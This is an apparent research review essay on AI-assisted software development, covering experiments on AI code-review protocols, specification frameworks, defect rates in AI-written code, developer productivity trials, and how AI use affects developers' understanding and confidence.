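Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, tested a written protocol for AI code review in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The protocol is a set of instructions for a model to examine the code's design, security, interfaces and maintainability in turn, then challenge its own findings and withdraw the weak ones. Kwon compared it with a short prompt to report all design and security defects.

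The models reviewed five files of 100 to 219 lines, mostly code that controls what AI agents may do. A quality-assurance engineer had already listed eight defects in these files. In the first run, the model fully identified two of the eight with the protocol and none with the short prompt. Including partial matches, it identified five with the protocol and four with the short prompt.

However, both reviews ran in the same session, and the person who graded them knew which was which. Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions, using a model from another company as a grader that wasn't told which prompt had produced each review. This time the protocol found 6 of a possible 24 defects and the short prompt found 5. Kwon also withdrew a claim that the short prompt exaggerated how serious defects were, because blind graders downgraded all seven findings that either review had put in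 the top category.

Kwon then ran a larger test, fixing the design and the rules for interpreting the results in advance. A smaller model and a larger one each used both prompts, for a total of 184 reviews. The files contained 16 known defects, including some publicly disclosed security flaws. The table shows how each change affected the share of known defects found, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

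| Change | Partial matches count | Only full matches count |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol instead of one sentence | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) |
| Larger model instead of smaller | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) |

The protocol didn't help and may have done harm. The official verdict was "cannot decide" because the rules didn't cover a protocol that lowered the score. The protocol also showed no benefit in a repeat with the previous generation of models.

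The protocol was about 54 kilobytes long, which may have distracted the models, and the test can't separate the effects of length and structure. A shorter checklist or a protocol for human reviewers might do better. But on this evidence, a team has more reason to pay for a better model than to write a long protocol for its AI reviewer.

### From 57% to 84% with three reviewers

Kwon reports a more encouraging result from a companion paper then in preparation. A single AI review found 57% of the defects in five files from Kwon's own project, while a panel of three AI reviewers with different personas and separate sessions found 84%. Kwon doesn't mention an independent answer key in the summary, and a promising result in the first experiment disappeared under blind grading.

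Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the personas helped, because the panel had three attempts and the single reviewer had one. Three independent reviewers who each catch 57% of defects would together miss 0.43³, or about 8%, and catch 92%. The panel did worse than this, probably because its members missed some of the same defects. To isolate the effect of the personas, Kwon would have to compare the panel with three runs of the same ordinary review.

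More reviewers also produce more false alarms, which someone has to read before rejecting. In the first experiment, blind graders from three model families judged about 10% to 20% of the findings to be factually wrong about the code.

### Static analysis and tests

Kwon also ran two static analysis tools on the original five files. Semgrep, which looks for security problems, found nothing in the four files that contained code. Ruff, a Python linter, flagged one of the eight known defects, an error handler that hid every kind of failure. Kwon concludes that static analysis and design review find different defects.

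That is plausible, but the files came from projects that already ran automatic checks, so developers may have fixed any defects that such tools can find before Kwon chose the files. A team that dropped its linter because of this result could let those defects back in. Three of the eight defects were problems in a document, such as text that broke off in the middle, and the AI reviewers missed all three in every run with either prompt.

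*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mathews and Nagappan, who found that models write better code when they receive tests along with the problem description. The paper also describes TDAD, a more elaborate system by Rehan (2026). One AI agent turns a written description of the desired behaviour into tests, and another revises its work until the tests pass.

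TDAD then checks the tests through *mutation testing*, which plants small faults and counts how many the tests catch. Planting defects to measure human reviewers works the same way. In 24 trials, the tests caught 86% to 100% of the planted faults. The finished work passed an average of 97% of separate hidden tests, but only 78% after the specification changed.

These are good scores, but TDAD produces instructions for AI agents, and ordinary programs may be harder. Farrag gives no results for the same tasks without the tests, so the scores don't show how many defects the tests prevented. Mutation testing also can't reveal a mistake in the specification, because the tests contain the same mistake.

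### The case for specifications

Farrag makes the broadest argument for adding structure. Farrag argues that AI tools make individual developers faster while the systems they build become less reliable. The tools do well on small, new pieces of code and worse on mature systems with many unwritten conventions, where experienced developers spend much of their time checking the output. Farrag proposes writing down what the code must do before an agent produces it.

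The argument borrows from *transaction cost economics*, a theory of when people need detailed contracts and close supervision instead of simple market deals. A specification acts like a contract with the agent, so it should be more valuable when the code is useful only in one system, when the same prompt can produce different programs, and when a team uses AI often enough to justify the effort of writing one.

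From this, Farrag derives a guide for choosing how much structure a task needs:

| Task | Possible failure | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, in new code | Cosmetic | Review after the agent finishes |
| Self-contained, in a mature system | Something stops working | Written description and targeted tests |
| Affects several parts of the system | Something stops working | Tests or a formal specification, approved before the agent starts |
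| Affects several parts of the system | Security or data breach | A project "constitution" of rules that all generated code must follow |

The table has no row for a self-contained function that checks passwords, although Farrag says elsewhere that work on authentication and payments needs a constitution. The point about spreading out the effort also fits constitutions better than specifications, because a team writes most of a constitution once but has to write a new specification for every feature.

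Farrag tested the approach with 14 engineers in three teams at one company. For two months, they used AI tools as usual. For the next two months, they made medium- and high-impact changes with Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source tool for writing specifications that agents follow.

| Measure | Before | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Working days per feature (median) | 8–12 | 6–9 |
| Late hotfixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
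| Rollbacks per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |

Every measure improved, but there was no control group, and Farrag describes the figures as approximate. The AI models may have improved during the four months, and the teams may have had easier work in the second half. The counts are also small. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the teams had six rollbacks in the first two months and one in the next two. If nothing had changed, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

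A specification for a medium feature took 45 to 90 minutes to write. If an escaped defect causes 40 hours of work, the specification has to lower the chance of one by about 2 to 4 percentage points to recover that time. If a defect causes 5 hours of work, the specification has to lower the chance by 15 to 30 points, which is impossible when the chance starts at 10%. These estimates exclude any time the specification saves during development.

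Farrag concludes that specification discipline, rather than model capability, is the main limit on dependable AI-assisted software. The pilot didn't compare models, so it can't support that ranking. Kwon's larger test suggests the opposite, although it involved reviewing code rather than writing it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and lists task specification, prompt design and developer expertise among the key influences on quality. Specifications therefore probably help, but nobody has shown that they matter more than the model.

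A written rule may also achieve little if nothing enforces it. On one task that Kwon based on a real incident, models missed a required extra step in all six runs. They missed it again in six runs with standing instructions and in six with a prompt to check their own work. This is a single task, but the result fits the advice of one of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees to put any important rule into the linter.

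### What happened to the 19% slowdown?

Farrag's evidence that AI makes software less reliable is weaker than it appears. One source is data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. If Faros counted bugs and pull requests over the same period, these teams had about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. They also completed 21% more tasks, so they had about 10% fewer bugs per task.

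In a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Farrag lists this as evidence of reduced reliability, but the main result is about time, not defects. The trial also used tools available between February and June 2025.

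In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower), and neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

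METR's other estimates are higher and less certain. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated the benefit before.

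The old slowdown is therefore a poor reason to adopt specifications today. A speedup wouldn't justify dropping them either, because faster work may contain more or fewer defects. Some participants in the follow-up said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, so even the time comparison wasn't between equivalent work.

### How often is AI-written code faulty?

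The benefit of any check depends on how many defects there are to find. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether AI-assisted code causes trouble for the next developer. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of those versions at random and extended it without AI.

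The second group's working time and code quality didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and the researchers concluded that any advantage from AI was at most small. This is reassuring about maintainability, but the experiment measured working time, test coverage and an automatic code quality score, and didn't track defects once the code was in use. It also ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the developers had probably read more of the code they accepted than developers using agents do.

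*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) is a much larger study that also covers agents. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects, each with a visible sign of AI authorship. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

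Most of these problems (89.3%) were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which wouldn't make a program fail. Only 0.5% of commits introduced a correctness problem that the tools could detect, and 1.7% introduced a possible security problem. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

One of the more serious cases was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites. The agent Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, so the function would crash whenever that line ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A single test that called the function would have exposed the mistake.

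Overall, 22.7% of the problems were still in the latest version of the code. Developers may not have repaired all of the other 77.3%, because a problem also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the code around it. In a sample checked by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real. Static analysis also misses code that doesn't do what the developer intended.

Liu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on human-written commits, so their figures don't show whether 9% is better or worse than what people produce. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the Java experiment, although Stolze and Strässle contrast the two and suggest that AI's effect on quality depends on the task and context.

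*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code from people and AI models, using more than 500,000 samples. The AI models produced fewer defective samples than people did in Python but many more in Java, and more samples with security vulnerabilities in both languages. The models were older ones that wrote functions from short descriptions, without running the code or seeing the rest of the project, so the results are weak evidence about a current agent that can test its own work.

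The most recent comparison is also the most favourable to AI-written code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including the text-search tool grep. They then tested the new versions and the latest human-written ones by fuzzing, which means running programs on generated inputs. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

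The researchers used many of the structures that frameworks recommend. Agents turned each program's manual into a checklist and a set of tests before writing any code. They then planned the design, another agent criticised it, and a person settled any ambiguity in the manual. The agents implemented one checklist item at a time and reran the tests after each.

Shafique and colleagues say the quality of the result depended heavily on this care. They may well be right, but they report no comparison with the same model without the process, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reliability came from the structure and how much from the model. The model may also have seen the original programs in training, although the researchers noticed no obvious similarities in the code.

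These conditions were unusually good, since few projects begin with a detailed manual that users have relied on for years. Shafique and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which agents added features to an existing program. The best agent's changes were both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. Fuzzing is also a limited test because it finds crashes and hangs but not wrong answers.

### When defects become rarer

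If models write code with fewer defects, the value of each check falls in proportion. The table shows the average time saved by a review that catches 60% of defects.

| Changes with a defect | Defect causes 40 hours of work | Defect causes 5 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 5% | 1 hour 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2% | 29 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

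At 2% or below, a 30-minute review isn't worthwhile in either column, but an automatic check that caught as many defects and took one minute of a developer's time would still be worthwhile in every case shown. As models improve, teams therefore have more reason to automate routine checks and save human review for changes where a mistake would be very expensive.

A lower defect rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer defects. Suppose a team's rate falls from 5% to 1% while agents increase its output from 100 changes a month to 500. The team still produces five defects a month. If each defect causes 40 hours of work and review catches three of the five, reviewing every change saves 120 hours a month, as before. But at half an hour per change, the reviews now take 250 hours instead of 50, so the team can no longer justify reading every change.

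Models may also get better at avoiding some defects than others. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 80 coding slips, such as undefined variables, and 20 misunderstandings of what the business wanted. Static analysis catches 70% of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, while someone who reviews the plans catches half the misunderstandings and no slips. If a new model makes 90% fewer slips but just as many misunderstandings, the checks compare as follows:

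| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per 1,000 changes | 100 | 28 |
| Caught by static analysis | 56 | 5.6 |
| Caught by plan review | 10 | 10 |

The total falls by 72%, but reviewing plans is as valuable as before. A team that cut all its checks by the same proportion would lose protection it still needed. It would do better to record which kinds of defect escape and adjust each check separately.

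A trial of a whole framework is also harder to run when defects are rarer. If ordinary practice releases defects in 2% of changes and a framework lowers this by the same 30%, to 1.4%, researchers would need about 7,300 changes in each group instead of 1,350. A team that merged 50 AI-written changes a month would take 12 years to supply one group, and the AI model it used would change many times before the trial ended.

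## Do these structures improve developers' judgement?

A framework could also be useful by making developers better judges of code, and researchers can test that with dozens of people instead of thousands of changes. An experiment can measure three parts of judgement. In the refund example, a developer with good judgement can explain what the code does when a guest in Los Angeles cancels, notices that London time is wrong, and knows how likely the code is to contain other mistakes.

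Nobody appears to have tested whether choosing a level of reliance, or working under oversight tiers, improves developers' judgement. Researchers have compared people who worked with and without AI, looked at different ways of using it, and tested individual steps meant to make people think.

### Do developers understand code that AI wrote?

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues ran an experiment with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. The professionals, for example, wrote a program to manage a gift list and added features to a Snake game. They had up to 75 minutes per task. A language model then wrote questions about each participant's code, such as where it checks that a number is above a certain limit. Participants could look at their code but couldn't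 use AI to answer.

The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for task, amount of code and participant experience, the researchers estimate that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11).

That loss seems modest given that people finished more than twice as much work with AI, but it varied a lot. Master's students who wrote a set of tests with AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who wrote it by hand. This was also the task where AI helped most. Only 12 students did it, so the exact figures are unreliable. The overall estimate of the loss may be too low, because many people got full marks without AI and the questions couldn't measure how much more they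 knew.

A coding agent may reduce understanding further, because the developer doesn't have to paste the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves.

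The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Both groups then added new features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did little better than the other group, although they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues calculate that the agent group would have done worse than the other group if both had started with equally good code. This calculation is less reliable than the direct comparison because it adjusts for the quality of the starting code, which the agent had affected.

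Not understanding one program matters less if the developer still learns enough to understand the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

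The AI group scored an average of 50% and the group without AI 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 17% but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

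The trial covered a single session with a chat assistant. It shows that people learned less from those two tasks, but it does not show that they would still know less after six months of using the library.

### Which ways of using AI go with better understanding?

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
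|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

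The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest average also let the assistant write the code, so doing that doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores. The main difference between them and the four who only pasted code was that they asked questions afterwards.

However, participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who wanted to learn Trio may have both asked more questions and concentrated harder. The groups were also very small, and the 86% score comes from only two people.

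The (Im)Paired Programming experiment has a similar pattern and the same weakness. Seven agent users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let the agent's changes through automatically. But the careful group had scored higher on a test of web programming before they began (71% against 60%). Even the careful group understood their code less well than the average chatbot user, which suggests that reviewing code can't fully replace writing it.

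Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, turn such differences into three *AI reliance personas*, or AIRELI for short:

- **Self-sufficient** developers understand the system, plan the change and write it themselves. AI only speeds them up.
- **Understanding-gated** developers understand and plan for themselves but may depend on AI to write and debug the code.
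- **AI-steered** developers depend on AI for the plan as well, and put the generated code where it tells them to.

The personas come from a study of 21 students who worked on an online shop with almost 250 files. The first task was to add customer registration, and the researchers randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. The second was to add customer login, and nobody could use AI or the web. After each task, the students sketched how the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions.

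Understanding hardly differed between people who had ChatGPT (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) and people who didn't (0.62). With so few participants, though, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 0.25 and a rise of 0.2, so this result doesn't contradict the larger experiments. The personas differed far more:

| Persona | Finished first task with ChatGPT | Finished first task without it | Finished second task | Average understanding |
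|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.76 |
| AI-steered | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.36 |

The last column is partly circular. Alakmeh and colleagues derived the personas from files that included each person's sketch and answers, so a low score helped to classify someone as AI-steered. They also acknowledge that prior skill matters a great deal. The table therefore can't show that using AI in a certain way causes poor understanding.

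The study does show that insisting on understanding can take a lot of time. With ChatGPT available, four of the five AI-steered students finished the first task, but only one of the five understanding-gated students did, because many in that group lost time evaluating and debugging ChatGPT's suggestions. None of the understanding-gated students finished the second task despite their better understanding, although one came close.

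Alakmeh and colleagues hypothesise that the benefit comes later, so a single session can't test it. They fear that AI-steered juniors look productive on simple tickets but build up "comprehension debt", a gap between what they can produce and what they understand, which slows them down when the work gets harder. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, offers some support for combining AI help with an understanding of the system. People with a medium understanding seemed able to finish tasks with AI that others failed without it, but understanding and planning mattered as much as the AI's help.

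### Making people stop and think

Understanding the code helps only if the developer uses that understanding to look for mistakes. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes a person think before accepting an AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement. A coding tool might ask the reviewer to predict what a function will return before showing the result.

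A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, with 199 participants, made forcing functions prominent in research on AI advice. According to Jarmak, forcing functions reduced overreliance where explanations didn't, but didn't eliminate it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) add that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on AI plans, which developers also have to approve. Their 214 participants used AI for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and analysing product reviews. The AI showed a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. Participants judged whether the work was ready, went through the step assigned to their group, and then judged it again:

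- **Assumptions:** they picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- **What if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.
- **Control:** they clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. A team that chose an exercise by asking developers which they preferred might therefore choose the wrong one. The same doubt applies to the guidelines and review tools that developers have rated highly but whose results no one has measured. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining the exercises may be ineffective or even harmful.

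An assumptions question would suit the refund plan, because a developer who has to say what the step "Compare the cancellation time with the check-in time" assumes may realise that it doesn't say which time zone to use. Participants in the experiment could choose from a list of possible assumptions or write their own. If an AI wrote the list for the refund plan and left out time zones, the developer would still have to think of them.

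Other experiments have been less encouraging. In one cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Their own experiment on manipulative travel and work advice also found no clear benefit from making people write a response to a warning. Plain warnings at the moment of manipulation had helped, but people who also had to write a response followed 63.0% of the bad recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the share with plain warnings or no warnings. The extra effort may have distracted them from the warning itself.

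One possible explanation for the mixed results is that a forcing function can make people look for mistakes, but this only helps if they know enough to recognise them. Participants in the writing tasks could compare the plan with the source documents, whereas someone assessing a patient's risk of violence can't look up the right answer. Code review includes both situations. A reviewer who slows down may well spot an undefined variable, but won't spot the refund mistake without knowing that the company has hotels abroad.

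### Have researchers tested this on programmers?

The closest test is a security experiment by Serafini and colleagues, in which developers received altered ChatGPT answers containing insecure code, such as a suggestion to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report that developers often trusted this code and failed to check it properly, but that security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of it. The experiment also tested warning messages from the AI, but Bappy and colleagues attribute the improvement only to the prompts and guidelines.

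A reminder of this kind could help even experts. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them write security-relevant code with an AI agent. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. The developers knew what could go wrong but didn't think of it when asking for a feature.

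Some developers had invented their own forcing functions. They kept prompt templates that included security requirements or, once the code worked, asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues say these habits were effective when people used them, but neither the tools nor the developers' organisations made sure that they did. The study had 15 participants and no comparison group, so it is a good source of ideas but weak evidence that any of them reduces vulnerabilities.

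There is also some evidence from teaching. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novice programmers had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received AI-generated code. This kept them mentally engaged and stopped them from copying passively. The restricted chatbot in the game-building experiment had a similar effect by making students write the code themselves. That experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the tools at random, but the chatbot worked by withholding help, and one student called it "totally useless".

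These results give a team reason to try a short question at the point of approval, especially since it can save time even if it exposes only a small share of defects. Suppose answering the question takes two minutes and 5% of changes contain a defect. If an escaped defect causes 5 hours of work, the question saves more time than it takes when it exposes more than about 13% of defects. If an escaped defect causes 40 hours of work, exposing 2% is enough.

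The question is hard to keep effective over many changes. Most forcing experiments lasted one session, whereas a developer may approve changes every day for years. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into the box. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment became much less likely to reject a dangerous command after 50 prompts, and a question that appears on every change could lose its effect in the same way. Jarmak also points out that if the deadline stays the same, each forced pause leaves less time for the changes that matter most. Asking only about high-stakes changes would help with both problems.

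### Do developers know how sure to be?

In an experiment by Perry and colleagues that predates coding agents, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Developers with this false confidence have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

People in the newer experiments seem more aware of their limits. After the first task in the online shop study, AI-steered students rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for self-sufficient students. Developers who learned Trio with AI reported learning less than those who learned it without. Students who built the game with an agent recognised that they understood their code less well, and their ratings correlated with their scores.

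These findings don't necessarily conflict with Perry's, because the questions were different. A developer who can't explain a function usually notices, but a security hole has no visible effect until someone exploits it. Developers may therefore be fairly good at judging how well they understand code but poor at judging whether it is correct. The Trio learners may also have been more modest because they had just taken a difficult quiz.

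Survey results are less consistent. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code, yet 73.7% named over-dependence on AI as a challenge and 64.2% named reduced understanding. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63.5% said both that they verify the code and that over-dependence is a challenge.

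The survey doesn't establish that developers see dependence in others but not in themselves, because someone can check every change and still worry about being unable to work without AI. Some interviewees in the same study spoke openly about their own habits. One said that dependence had become much greater and admitted to sometimes submitting AI-generated code without adequate review. Another had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what it did but not its code.

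Developers may have a loose standard for what counts as checking. Of the 20 interviewees, 19 said they develop their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, but 15 did so by asking AI for explanations and only six used documentation or other references. If the AI is wrong about the system, its explanation may contain the same mistake as its code.

More specific questions may produce more useful answers. A manager would probably learn more by asking "When did you last lose track of what the code was for?" than "Do you rely on AI too much?" Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do when they work with AI. They also reported having less control over its design and stepping through it with a debugger less often, but said that finding and fixing bugs was practically unchanged.

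A team could test confidence directly by asking reviewers, each time they approve a change, how likely it is to be correct, as researchers do with models' answers. Suppose a reviewer approves 40 changes and is 95% sure of each. About two should turn out to be faulty. If a later audit finds eight, the reviewer is almost certainly overconfident, because a reviewer whose 95% was accurate would get a result that bad less than once in a thousand times. The audit would need to look for faults the reviewer could have missed, such as security holes, or it would only confirm the reviewer's opinion.

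### Should developers choose their own level?

Several frameworks let developers choose how much to rely on AI. That is reasonable only if developers can tell which level of reliance suits them and then act on that judgement, and acting on it seems harder. Students who used the agent knew that they understood less but still preferred using it. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

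Managers can't tell from finished work whether developers understand their code. In the game-building experiment, novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A team that gave developers more freedom after a run of successful changes would therefore also give it to people who can't explain their code.

Years of experience don't reliably predict how well developers use AI either. Developers with more than seven years of experience also scored lower on average when they learned Trio with AI. In the security study, Bappy and colleagues compared people who had started their careers before AI tools, adopted them mid-career or always used them. These differences didn't reliably predict how securely they worked.

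A better basis is a small test of the judgement that the task requires. Developers could always choose a stricter level than the team's default, for example when they want to learn a new library. They could choose a looser one for important code only after explaining, without help from AI, what that code does in a specific case. Alakmeh and colleagues similarly suggest that juniors first work out how the relevant parts of the system fit together, then draft a plan, and only then hand over small, well-defined steps. Like the advice that novices should do most of the work themselves, this suggestion fits the evidence on learning, but nobody has tested it as a rule for a team.

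The rule should also account for the time it takes to follow. When both groups had ChatGPT, the understanding-gated students finished far less than the AI-steered ones, which would be a poor trade-off for a throwaway prototype. The hotel-booking site's team could let anyone delegate the wording of a confirmation email, but ask whoever submits the refund change to work out on paper what happens to a guest in Los Angeles who cancels 50 hours before check-in.
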